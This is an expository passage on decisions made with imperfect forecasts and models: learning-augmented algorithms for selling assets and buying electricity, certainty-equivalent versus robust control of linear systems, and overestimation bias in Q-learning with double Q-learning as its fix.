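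Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the inputs were at fault. DeMiguel and his co-authors had estimated expected returns from only the previous five or ten years, so the estimates were mostly noise. With longer histories, or even rough but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually did better than equal weights. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the comparison had also favoured equal weights by focusing on methods that take extreme positions and trade heavily. They found that simpler methods, which ignore correlations and never sell short, could beat equal weights even after high trading costs.

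These replies are compatible with the original result. Equal weighting makes the strong assumption that the investor knows nothing that distinguishes one asset from another. It works well when the assets are similar, like the diversified groups of shares in many of these tests, and badly when the investor has good reason to think that they differ. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined the two approaches by putting part of the money in an optimised portfolio and the rest in equal weights. The mixture did better than equal weights alone in most of their tests. It is a form of shrinkage with equal weights as the prior, and it puts more of the money in the optimised portfolio as the investor gathers more data.

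## Using a price forecast with a worst-case guarantee

A battery operator can learn how far to trust its price forecasts from the errors of previous days, but someone selling a single asset may have one forecast and no record of how reliable it is. Computer scientists have designed learning-augmented algorithms for this case. These algorithms use the forecast to do better when it is right and guarantee a limit on the loss when it is wrong, without assuming how often either happens. The approach spread after two papers in 2018, one on which data to keep in a computer's fast memory and one that included the problem of whether to rent or buy skis for a season of unknown length. Researchers have since applied it to many other problems, including the control of linear systems.

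### Selling once

Suppose an owner has one asset to sell. Offers arrive one at a time, always between 100 and 400, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An owner who refuses all the earlier offers has to take the last one, which may be only 100. Maximin gives no guidance on which rule to use for accepting offers, because the worst result of every rule is 100. The competitive ratio, which does distinguish between rules, is the highest price offered divided by the price the owner gets, in the worst case for that rule. A lower ratio is better, and 1 is perfect.

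Without a forecast, the best rule is to accept the first offer of at least 200. If one arrives, the owner gets at least 200 and could have had at most 400. If none arrives, the owner may get only 100 and could have had just under 200. The worst-case ratio is 2 either way, and moving the threshold up or down makes one of the two cases worse. In general, the best threshold is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest possible prices. The worst-case ratio is then √θ, where θ is the highest possible price divided by the lowest.

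Suppose the owner has a forecast of the highest offer. An owner who trusts it completely will wait for that price. If the forecast is 400 and the best offer is 399, the owner refuses it and may end up with 100, for a ratio of 3.99.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines two measures for such rules. Consistency is a rule's competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is its competitive ratio however wrong the forecast is. Waiting for the forecast price has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 4, while ignoring the forecast gives 2 for both.

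*Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that averaging the two thresholds fails as a compromise. For any forecast below 200, the average is above the price the owner expects. If the forecast is 198, for example, the average of 198 and 200 is 199. When the forecast is right, no offer reaches that threshold, and the owner may get 100 instead of 198. The consistency is therefore still 2, no better than without a forecast, and the robustness has risen to 3. Averaging does help when the forecast is high.

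Sun and colleagues' own rule avoids this. A parameter λ runs from 0 for complete trust in the forecast to 1 for none, and the robustness γ and consistency η are

γ = [√((1 − λ)² + 4λθ) − (1 − λ)] / 2λ and η = θ/γ

With θ = 4 and λ = 0.5, γ is about 2.37 and η about 1.69. The threshold then depends on the forecast in three ways:

- If the forecast is below 169, the threshold is 169. The owner may miss the best offer, but getting 100 when the best was under 169 is a ratio of at most 1.69.
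- If the forecast is between 169 and 237, the threshold is 118.6 + 0.297 × the forecast. This is never above the forecast, so the owner always sells at the threshold or better when the forecast is right.
- If the forecast is 237 or more, the threshold is 237. With a correct forecast of 400, the owner gets at least 237, for a ratio of 1.69. If the best offer falls just short of 237, the owner may get 100, for a ratio of 2.37.

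| Rule | Ratio if the forecast is right | Ratio whatever the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for the forecast price | 1 | 4 |
| Average the two thresholds | 2 | 3 |
| Sun and colleagues' rule, λ = 0.5 | 1.69 | 2.37 |

### The price of consistency

The last rule gives up some protection, because its worst ratio is 2.37, compared with 2 for an owner who ignores the forecast. Sun and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the forecast is 400, the offers rise gradually from 100, and the owner would sell at a price x. If the forecast is right, the ratio is 400/x. But if the offers stop just below x and collapse to 100, the ratio is x/100. The product of these ratios is 4 for any x, so consistency times robustness can never be less than θ. An owner who wants a ratio of 1.25 when the forecast is right must therefore accept a ratio of at least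 3.2 when it is wrong. A rule that reaches this limit is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule improves one ratio without making the other worse.

The two ratios are worst cases over all possible forecasts, so a Pareto-optimal rule may still do poorly for a particular one. If the forecast is 200, Sun and colleagues' rule sets a threshold of 178, which gives a ratio of 1.12 if the forecast is right and 2.25 at worst. A threshold of 200 would improve these to 1 and 2. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) addresses this by defining and optimising consistency and robustness separately for each forecast. The drawback in this example is that an owner whose best offer is 199 may end up with 100 if the threshold is 200, but would have sold at a threshold of 178.

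### Selling a little at a time

When an owner can sell in fractions, such as when exchanging dollars for yen, the problem is called one-way trading. An owner who sells gradually has already sold something if the price collapses and still has something left if it rises. Without a forecast, selling gradually lowers the best possible ratio from 2 to about 1.60. The owner starts selling at 160, has sold half by the time the price reaches 235, and sells the last of it at 400. At every point, the owner has sold just enough to end up with the highest price so far divided by 1.60, even if the price then falls to 100 and the rest has to be sold there.

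A forecast also helps an owner more if they can sell in fractions. Suppose the forecast is 400 and the owner will accept a ratio of 2 at worst. The best plan is to wait until the price reaches 200 and then, as it rises further, sell only as much as the guarantee requires. By the time the price reaches 400, the owner has sold about 55% at an average of 282. They sell the remaining 45% at 400, for a total of 335 and a ratio of 1.19. An owner who had to sell everything at once could get a ratio below 2 when the forecast was right only by risking a ratio above 2 when it was wrong.

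A simpler plan is to divide the asset, sell one part by the safe method and hold the other until the price reaches the forecast. In *Online Search with Predictions*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied the sale of any number of equal units, which includes the single sale and one-way trading as extreme cases, and found that dividing the asset this way gives worse guarantees than the optimal rule. To keep the worst ratio at 2 in the example, the owner would have to sell about two thirds of the asset by the safe method, and the ratio with a correct forecast would be 1.34 instead of 1.19. The owner would start selling the safe part at 160, earlier than the overall guarantee requires.

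### Brittleness

Consistency describes only what happens when the forecast is exactly right, which it almost never is. In *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2024), Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that every Pareto-optimal rule for one-way trading is brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small forecast error can raise the rule's ratio to its robustness. In the last example, the owner kept 45% of the asset to sell at 400. If the price peaks at 399 and collapses, that 45% sells at 100 and the owner's total falls from 335 to just under 200, compared with about 249 for an owner with no forecast.

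To fix this, Elenter and colleagues let the owner specify a profile, which sets how the ratio should depend on the forecast's error. The algorithm works through the possible peak prices from lowest to highest and calculates the least the owner must have sold by each one to meet the profile's ratios up to that point. The profile is feasible if the total does not exceed the whole asset. Suppose the owner has a forecast of 400 and wants the best ratio available for any peak between 360 and 400, and a ratio of 2 for any lower peak. The best ratio is then about 1.26. If the price reaches 400, the owner gets 318, compared with 335 under the Pareto-optimal rule. If it stops at 399, the owner gets 317, compared with 200. The owner gives up 17 in the first case and gains 117 in the second, so it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the Pareto-optimal rule.

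Elenter and colleagues tested a similar profile on simulated prices between 1 and 100, with true peaks within 10% of the forecast. The profile did 20% to 50% better than the Pareto-optimal rule when the peak was below the forecast, and 10% to 20% worse when it was above. The average improvement was 22%. The simulated prices all rose steadily and then collapsed, which is the worst case for these rules and not how markets usually behave. They also give an adaptive rule that recalculates after each price to take advantage of easier sequences, but this rule is even more brittle.

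For a single sale, the owner can avoid the brittleness of Sun and colleagues' rule without giving up either guarantee. The brittleness comes from a jump in the threshold, which is 189 when the forecast is slightly below 237 but 237 when the forecast is 237. An owner with a forecast of 237 therefore refuses a best offer of 236. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, identified this problem and proposed choosing the threshold at random from a range below 237. With a range of 194 to 237, the guaranteed ratios for average revenue weaken from 1.69 and 2.37 to about 1.86 and 2.62.

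Later that year, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, found a better solution by working out every threshold rule that achieves the optimal pair of ratios. One of these rules extends the sloping middle part of Sun and colleagues' rule, which reaches 237 exactly when the forecast is 400. With this extension, a forecast of 237 gives a threshold of 189, and a forecast of 300 gives 208. The ratios are still 1.69 and 2.37, but the rule guarantees a ratio of about 1.77 when the forecast is 10% too high. Benomar and colleagues also proved that no rule with the same two ratios can guarantee a slower linear decline in performance as the error grows.

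They compared the two rules on Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024, often replacing the last price in a ten-week window with the lowest in the data to imitate a crash. With perfect forecasts, the rules did equally well in the worst windows. As the forecasts got worse, the original rule's performance quickly fell to its worst-case guarantee, while the new rule's declined gradually.

### Buying electricity with a peak charge

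Large electricity customers often pay for their highest rate of use as well as for the energy itself. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, a paper from October 2026, extended the trading problem to these customers. A buyer needs one unit of electricity by a deadline and pays

(price × amount, summed over all periods) + C × (largest amount bought in one period)

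A low price is a reason to buy a lot at once, but doing so sets a peak that the buyer cannot undo later.

Mixing a forecast-based plan with a safe one wastes some money in ordinary trading, but it can cost far more when there is a peak charge. Suppose a factory has 100 hours to buy its unit, prices range from 0 to 10, and C is 500. Buying 0.01 every hour costs at most 10 for energy and 5 for the peak. A plan based on a bad forecast might be to buy everything in one hour, which costs at least 500. If the factory gives this plan a weight of only 10% and spreads the rest evenly, its largest purchase is 0.109, and the peak charge alone is about 55. Without a peak charge, the bad plan would affect only a tenth of the purchase, but with one the factory also pays for a tenth of the plan's peak, which may be many times the peak it needed.

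Bibbens and colleagues' algorithm limits the size of each purchase instead. A buyer who largely trusts the advice keeps up with the total it recommends, but never buys more in one period than the range of possible prices divided by C. In the example, this cap is 10/500 = 0.02, so the peak charge is at most 10. The cap never raises the total cost above that of the advised plan, because delaying part of a purchase adds at most 10 per unit to its price, and when the advice exceeds the cap, the smaller peak saves more than that. The algorithm also starts buying early enough to meet the deadline without exceeding the cap.

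A buyer with less trust also sets a budget for following the advice. The algorithm adds up what the advised purchases would cost, including their peak charge, and stops following the advice when the total reaches the budget. Meanwhile, it makes its own purchases whenever the price is below a target, and buys more the further the price falls. Bad advice can then add at most a fixed amount to the cost.

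The researchers tested the algorithm on prices from the grids of California, New England, Texas and the Mid-Atlantic states. The buyer had one day, divided into 96 periods. Its advice was the schedule that would have been best at the prices set the day before. On average, the algorithms that used this advice came within about 20% of the cost with perfect foresight. With the trust setting at the middle of its range, the new algorithm's average ratio was about 22% lower than that of an equal mixture of the advice and the safe plan.

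But blindly following the advice did about as well, because the day-ahead prices were good forecasts. The protection helped only when the researchers deliberately corrupted the advice. The new algorithm's costs then rose more slowly than those of blind following or mixing. The formal guarantee is also very weak here. With C at half the highest price, as in the main test, and the trust setting in the middle, the proven limit is about 206 times the cost with perfect foresight. Under the same assumptions, any schedule that buys exactly one unit costs at most 288 times as much as with perfect foresight. The true worst case may be much better than the proven limit, but the good test results came more from the forecasts than from the guarantee.

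### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees require the agent to know the lowest and highest possible prices in advance. If the price in the first example could fall to 50 instead of 100, accepting the first offer of at least 200 would give a worst-case ratio of 4 instead of 2. With no limits on prices, no rule can guarantee any ratio. An agent can assume very wide limits to be safe, but this weakens the guarantee. In the Bitcoin test, the highest price was 28 times the lowest, so the best guarantee without a forecast was a ratio of 5.3.

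Those limits also came from the data used for the test, and a trader in 2020 could not have known that the price would reach $108,946. In the electricity test, Bibbens and colleagues set the upper limit at a level that 1% of actual prices exceeded, and treated negative prices as zero. The guarantee does not cover days when the price exceeds the limit. A learning-augmented algorithm's guarantee therefore holds however wrong the forecast is, but it depends on price limits that may themselves be estimates.

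The basic framework also does not account for how likely each error is. The agent must choose λ before it knows how wrong the forecast will be, and it cannot make that choice from consistency and robustness alone. An agent who sells repeatedly can learn a good setting from experience. Sun and colleagues tested this on 250 week-long Bitcoin sales, using the previous week's highest price as the forecast. The learned setting did noticeably better than ignoring the forecast, and its average profit approached that of the best fixed setting.

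Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, proposed a method for agents who have some idea of the forecast's reliability. If the forecast is wrong with a probability of at most δ, the agent minimises

(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness

For an owner with a forecast of 400, the best threshold by this measure is 200 × √((1 − δ)/δ), up to a maximum of 400. If the forecast has a 50% chance of being right, the owner should ignore it and use 200. At 60% the threshold is 245, and at 80% the owner should wait for 400. Setting λ at 0.5 gives a threshold of 237, which is best for an owner who thinks the forecast has about a 58% chance of being right.

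A forecast of a single price is almost never exactly right, so the method also accepts a range. If the highest offer has an 80% chance of being between 360 and 400, the owner should set the threshold at 360. A technique called conformal prediction can turn any forecaster's past errors into such a range, provided the new case resembles the old ones. This again requires a record of past errors, which the owner making a single sale did not have.

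## Feedback control with a wrong model or an unreliable forecast

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures the effect of its last action every few moments and then acts again. This lets it correct many mistakes even when their cause is unknown. But if its model is wrong enough, each correction can make the next deviation larger.

### Acting on an estimated model

Suppose a chemical reactor should run at a fixed temperature, and the state x is the number of degrees above it. Every minute the controller measures x and adds or removes heat, which is the input u. The state a minute later is

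next x = a·x + u + w

where w is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The number a describes what happens to a deviation if the controller does nothing. If a = 1.2, a reactor that is 10 degrees too hot will be 12 degrees too hot a minute later.

A controller that knows a chooses u = −a·x. This cancels everything except the noise, so the state has a variance of σ², the lowest possible. In practice the controller has only an estimate of a. Under certainty equivalence, engineers design the controller as if the estimate were exact, as a plug-in optimiser would. If the estimate is off by e, a fraction e of each deviation survives, and the next state is e·x + w. The variance settles at σ²/(1 − e²), which exceeds the minimum by e²/(1 − e²):

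| Error in the estimate of a | Excess variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 426% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Small errors in the estimate of a do little harm because the controller keeps measuring. Suppose a is 1.2, the estimate is 1.1, and the reactor is 10 degrees too hot. Ignoring noise, the controller's first action leaves the reactor 1 degree too hot, its second 0.1 degrees, and its third 0.01. If the controller had stopped measuring after the first action, the remaining degree would have grown to 32 degrees by the twentieth minute. If the estimate is off by 1, each action leaves a deviation as large as the one before, so the noise accumulates without limit.

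### Why small errors cost so little

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard version of this problem for systems with many state variables and inputs. The next state is Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the states and inputs. If A and B are known, the best input is the current state multiplied by a fixed matrix that a computer can easily calculate.

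*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if the errors in A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's excess cost is at most a constant times ε². In a one-variable example where a is 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and the cost is x² + u², the lowest possible average cost is 1.618.

| Estimate of a | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Excess over the minimum |
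|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.370 | 1.707 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 1.774 | 1.639 | 1.3% |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the excess cost. The predicted cost is much less reliable. With an estimate of 0.9, the actual cost is 0.156 above the prediction but only 0.022 above the minimum, so the disappointment is about seven times the regret.

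The regret is small because the cost changes smoothly with the strength of the controller's response and is flat at its lowest point. An agent that chooses between separate options lacks this protection, because a small error can switch it to a different option. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that any planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost has a regret of at most twice the largest error in the predicted costs. If every prediction is within 0.2 of the truth, the regret can reach 0.4, which happens when the best plan looks 0.2 worse than it is and the chosen one looks 0.2 better. Halving the errors halves this limit, whereas halving a small model error in the LQR problem cuts the regret to about a quarter.

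The regulator also has less opportunity to pick a response whose value it has overestimated by chance, because the predicted costs of all its possible responses depend on the same few estimated numbers.

### When a small error is not small enough

How small ε must be depends on the system. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, tested a slightly unstable system in which inputs were heavily penalised. In a one-variable version, a is 1.01 and the cost is 0.001x² + u². If a is estimated at 0.95, deviations seem to die out by themselves, so the certainty-equivalent controller uses small inputs that remove only 0.9% of the deviation at each step. Without control, deviations actually grow by 1% a step, so the controller does not quite stop the growth. An error of 0.06 is enough to make the cost infinite, although the reactor could tolerate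 an error of almost 1.

A robust controller is one designed to work acceptably for every model in some range. If the engineer knows only that a could be 0.95 or 1.01, the choice looks like this:

| Share of the deviation removed per step | Excess cost if a is 0.95 | Excess cost if a is 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (best for 0.95) | 0% | No limit |
| 2.6% | 21% | 20% |
| 4.2% (best for 1.01) | 68% | 0% |

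Removing 2.6% is roughly the minimax regret choice when regret is measured in percentages. It performs worse than certainty equivalence if the estimate is right, but it keeps the system stable if the estimate is wrong.

Dean and colleagues' full system had three weakly linked variables of this kind. They estimated the model from short experiments with random inputs, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Even after 60 experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the system in only about 80 of the 100 runs. When it did, it often performed better than the robust controllers. But users could not tell from the standard calculation when it would fail, whereas with the robust method they could see that there was no solution if the uncertainty was too large.

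Dean and colleagues proved that their robust controller's excess cost is at most proportional to the model error ε. Mania and colleagues point out that this is a worse rate than the ε² of certainty equivalence, but that the guarantee holds for much larger errors. Certainty equivalence is therefore attractive when the model is accurate, and robust control when it is inaccurate.

The typical error in an estimated model shrinks as 1/√N after N experiments, so the two results imply excess costs of order 1/N for certainty equivalence and 1/√N for robust control. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved that a robust controller that minimises the worst-case regret also achieves 1/N. Its bound is still a larger multiple of 1/N than the bound for certainty equivalence. The paper's experiments suggest that caution does raise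 the excess cost, but the paper does not prove this. For many systems, its bounds also require much less data for robust control than for certainty equivalence.

Fujinami and colleagues also studied domain randomisation, a popular method in robotics that minimises the average cost over many plausible models. With a suitable choice of models, it matches the long-run efficiency of certainty equivalence. It also guards against instability, because a controller that fails to stabilise some share of the models has an infinite average cost. They conjecture that it needs more data than one of the other two methods and less than the other, and their simulations support this.

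Engineers can also combine the approaches by minimising the cost under the estimated model while requiring the controller to keep the system stable for all models in the range. In Dean and colleagues' test, this performed nearly ten times better than minimising their upper bound on the worst-case cost. Mania and colleagues explain that when the model is accurate enough, the stability requirement no longer affects the choice of controller, so the method becomes certainty equivalence.

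### When the controller must also estimate the state

So far the controller has measured the state exactly. If its sensors are noisy or cover only part of the state, it usually estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and then adjusts the prediction towards the latest measurement. Combining this filter with the regulator gives linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which is optimal if the model is exactly right and the noise is Gaussian.

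A continuous-time LQR controller that measures the full state is guaranteed to keep the system stable as long as its inputs have more than half the effect that the model assumes. This stability margin covers errors in the strength of the input, but not every error in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

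Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to inputs, and s the strength of the noise in the system relative to the noise in the measurement. The system becomes unstable if the input is stronger than the model assumes by a proportion of more than

1 / [(2 + √(4 + q)) × (2 + √(4 + s))]

The margin is 5.6% if q and s are both 1, 0.7% if they are both 100, and 0.01% if they are both 10,000. Larger values can make it as small as one likes.

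Measurement protects the controller less in this case because the filter uses the same wrong model to estimate the state from the measurements. It calculates the effect each input should have had on the state, so its estimate is wrong if the actual effect was larger. Doyle also noted that the margin shrinks when designers give inputs less weight or assume more noise in the system. Many engineers had made these changes because they believed this reduced sensitivity to errors. He advised testing the margins of every design.

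Mania and colleagues' result extends to LQG control, where the excess cost is also of order ε² when the errors are small enough. This is compatible with Doyle's example because the threshold for "small enough" depends on the system and can be arbitrarily low.

### Robust control and the small-gain condition

H-infinity control designs the controller to tolerate model errors. Its central measure, the H-infinity norm, is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance. A model error acts like a disturbance that grows with the state. If the size of the error times this factor is below 1 (the small-gain condition), the error's effect shrinks on each trip around the loop and the system stays stable.

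In the reactor, the estimated model predicts that a disturbance affects the state for one step and then disappears, so the amplification is 1 and the controller can tolerate any error below 1. In the example with expensive inputs, the estimated model predicts that 94.1% of each deviation remains after a step under the certainty-equivalent controller. A constant disturbance builds up to 1/(1 − 0.941), or about 17 times its size, so the tolerable error is 1/17, or about 0.059, just below the actual error of 0.06. Removing 2.6% of the deviation per step lowers the amplification to about 13 and raises the tolerable error to 0.076.

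The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but often stricter than necessary, because it ignores the direction of the error. In the second example, an error in the other direction would be harmless even if it were many times larger, because deviations would die out faster than expected. Guarding against errors that cannot occur makes a controller too cautious, and multiplier preferences can make an agent too cautious for the same reason.

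Robust control also requires a limit on the model error, which the engineer must usually estimate. Dean and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, and in their test the limits were about twice the true errors. But the bootstrap generates its artificial data from a linear model, so if the real system is not linear, the estimated limit may be far too small.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) considers a controller that knows the system but not the distribution of the noise. A linear response to the measurements remains optimal even when the controller prepares for the worst distribution in a large set that includes many non-Gaussian ones.

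### Forecasts of disturbances

Suppose the model is right and the controller also has a forecast of the next disturbance, perhaps from a neural network of unknown reliability. In the reactor example, the controller can choose u = −a·x − λ × forecast, where λ is a trust parameter between 0 and 1. The next state is then the disturbance minus λ times the forecast.

If the disturbances have a variance of 1 and the forecast has an independent error with a variance of 4, trusting the forecast fully gives the state a variance of 4, and ignoring it gives 1. The best setting, λ = 0.2, gives 0.8. This λ equals the weight 1/(1 + 4) from the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. Even a bad forecast can therefore reduce the state's variance if its error variance is known.

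Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, extended this idea to the full linear quadratic problem, with forecasts of all future disturbances. They study the ratio of the controller's cost to the cost under perfect foresight. With λ = 1, this ratio is 1 if the forecasts are right but can grow without limit if they are wrong. Setting λ = 0 keeps the ratio bounded, but good forecasts then do not improve it.

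Consistency and robustness, the measures used for selling an asset, are a poor guide here. Li and colleagues describe a rule that follows the forecasts until their total error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores them. Over a long enough period, this rule has a perfect consistency of 1 and almost the best possible robustness. The seller could not have both, because one bad forecast could ruin the only sale. But the rule is nearly useless, because it abandons the forecasts after even a tiny total error.

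Their main method instead adjusts λ continually. At each step it finds the value that would have minimised the extra cost so far, given the forecasts and the disturbances that followed. For the reactor, this is

λ = sum of (disturbance × forecast) / sum of (forecast²)

Suppose the forecasts so far were 4, −2 and 6, and the disturbances were 2, −1 and 3. Then λ = 28/56 = 0.5, which exactly corrects the forecasts because each is twice the actual disturbance. If the forecasts are unrelated to the disturbances, λ moves towards zero.

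Li and colleagues proved that the cost ratio of this method levels off as the forecast error grows, but their bound also includes a term that depends on how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. If a forecaster is accurate for months and then fails, λ will still be high when the failure begins, and the bound may be too weak to be useful.

In simulations of a robot following an unknown path and of electric-car charging, the method did nearly as well as the best fixed λ at each level of error. It also worked for balancing a pole on a moving cart, a nonlinear problem for which the controller used only a linear approximation. All the proofs assume that A and B are exactly right. The controller needs the value of each past disturbance, and if it calculates this from the change in the state, an error in the model will look like an error in the forecast.

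### Learning trust in model predictive control

Many industrial controllers use model predictive control. As *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (2025) describes it, the controller measures the current state, predicts the uncertain quantities and solves an optimisation problem for the period ahead. It repeats this as new measurements arrive, so it carries out only the first part of each plan.

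*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) adapted the trust parameter to this method, including for nonlinear systems with limits on their states and inputs. The controller mixes the forecast with a safe default, such as zero, and plans using the mixture. A forecast for five steps ahead can be checked only five steps later, so after that delay the controller moves λ in the direction that would have reduced a bound on the extra cost. The guarantee no longer depends on how much the disturbances vary. For linear quadratic problems, Li also proved that no controller that mixes forecasts this way can do better by more than a constant factor.

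In one simulation, a robot followed a path for 200 steps. Its forecasts were perfect except in the middle third, when an attack added large errors to two out of every five. Ordinary model predictive control became unstable. Li's controller reduced λ to almost zero during the attack and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested.

The guarantee still requires the controller to eventually learn the exact value of everything it forecast. Li also assumes that any action that keeps the system within its limits for one possible disturbance does so for all of them. Safety therefore comes from knowing the range of possible disturbances in advance, and learning the right λ only reduces the cost.

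### Which forecast errors matter

A more accurate forecast does not necessarily improve control, just as it did not always help the battery operator. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) gives the example of a forecast whose average error falls by 4%. Traffic may not improve if the forecast gets more accurate only away from the two intersections where the choice of signal settings makes a difference.

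*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) explains that how much a forecast error matters depends on the chosen plan. Suppose a plan would leave the state z units from its target, a disturbance w is added to that deviation, and the cost is the square of the total, z² + 2zw + w². If the forecast of the average disturbance is wrong by d, but the forecast of w² is right, the predicted cost is wrong by 2zd. The same forecast error therefore changes the predicted cost more the further from the target the plan aims, and not at all when it aims exactly at the target.

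These errors can cancel out in one set of conditions and not in another. Suppose a controller overestimates the cost of its plans by 2 at low speeds and underestimates it by 2 at high speeds. If it makes half its trips at each speed, its predictions are right on average. If high-speed trips rise to 80%, it will underestimate the average cost by 1.2, although neither the forecaster nor the controller has changed. Preciado developed a method for checking in advance which changes of this kind would invalidate a test.

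However, in Preciado's simulation, a correction that focused on the errors known to matter did worse than a general-purpose one of equal complexity. The focused correction reduced the average cost by 2.6% and the general one by 3.2%, and the general one did better in all 200 repetitions. The simulated controllers committed to a complete plan at the start, so the results do not show how either correction would work with feedback.

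The problem is more serious when a planner searches many action sequences with a learned model. According to *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, low average prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for good control. As with the drug doses, the search may select actions unlike any in the data, and the model's error on those actions can be large however low its average error is.

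## Learned value estimates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Many such agents learn an estimate of how valuable each action is and take the action with the highest estimate, rather than using a model to search through plans. They calculate most of these estimates from their other estimates, so an error in one can spread to many, even if the rewards measure exactly what the designer wants.

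### How the maximum spreads errors

The value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation, or state, s and acts as well as possible from then on. A reward t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. If action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

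target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, and the actions available in s′ have estimates of 10, 8 and 7. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If Q(s, a) was 5 and the agent moves it a tenth of the way to the target, it becomes 5.5. Researchers call updating one estimate with another "bootstrapping", a term unrelated to the statistical bootstrap.

The maximum brings the optimizer's curse into every update. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size for a state with n equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors that are equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is the formula for the most optimistic of n bidders. After discounting, each update adds

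γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.6ε. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to this figure in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and smaller in games with few good moves.

Bootstrapping makes the total much larger. If every state along a path adds 0.6ε, the total at each state is 0.6ε plus 0.9 times the total at the next state, and it approaches 6ε for states far from the end.

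Overestimation can reverse the order in which an agent ranks states by value. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, the discount is 0.95, and there are five actions with errors of up to 0.1. The average overestimate before discounting is 0.067, so the state before the goal gets a value of 0.95 × 1.067 = 1.013 instead of 0.95. Values then rise with distance from the goal, and the agent has no reason to approach it. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulation of a robot with five actions, learning failed completely at discounts of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

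Q-learning can overestimate values even when the rewards are not noisy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) studied DQN, which had learned to play Atari games by Q-learning with a neural network. The games were deterministic, but DQN still overestimated its values, sometimes vastly, and in some games its scores fell when the overestimation began. They also proved that overestimation does not require the errors to be independent. If n actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(n − 1)).

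Overestimation is harmful because it is larger in some states than in others, whereas an equal bias in every value would be harmless. Bootstrapping passes these false differences on to other value estimates. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, found that overestimates can also take longer to disappear than underestimates. The proven limit on how long errors last can be weaker for positive errors than for negative ones, although positive errors need not last longer in every run.

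Neural networks add their own bias because they treat similar states alike. A reward that raises an action's value in one state probably also raises its value in the next state, which often looks almost identical. The next update uses that raised value. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found signs of this in the Atari game *Alien*. After a rewarded action, the same action had the highest estimated value in the next state far more often than other actions did. This pattern did not appear after unrewarded actions.

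### Double Q-learning

In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed separating the choice of the best action from the estimate of its value. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and learns as follows:

1. It takes an action, using both tables to choose, and observes the reward and the new state.
2. It picks one of the tables at random to update. Suppose it picks A.
3. It finds the action with the highest value in A for the new state.
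4. It looks up that action's value in B, and moves A's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value from B.

When the agent updates B, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so a lucky result that makes an action look best in A does not also raise its value in B. Cross-fitting uses the same idea to estimate the value of the option that performed best in an experiment.

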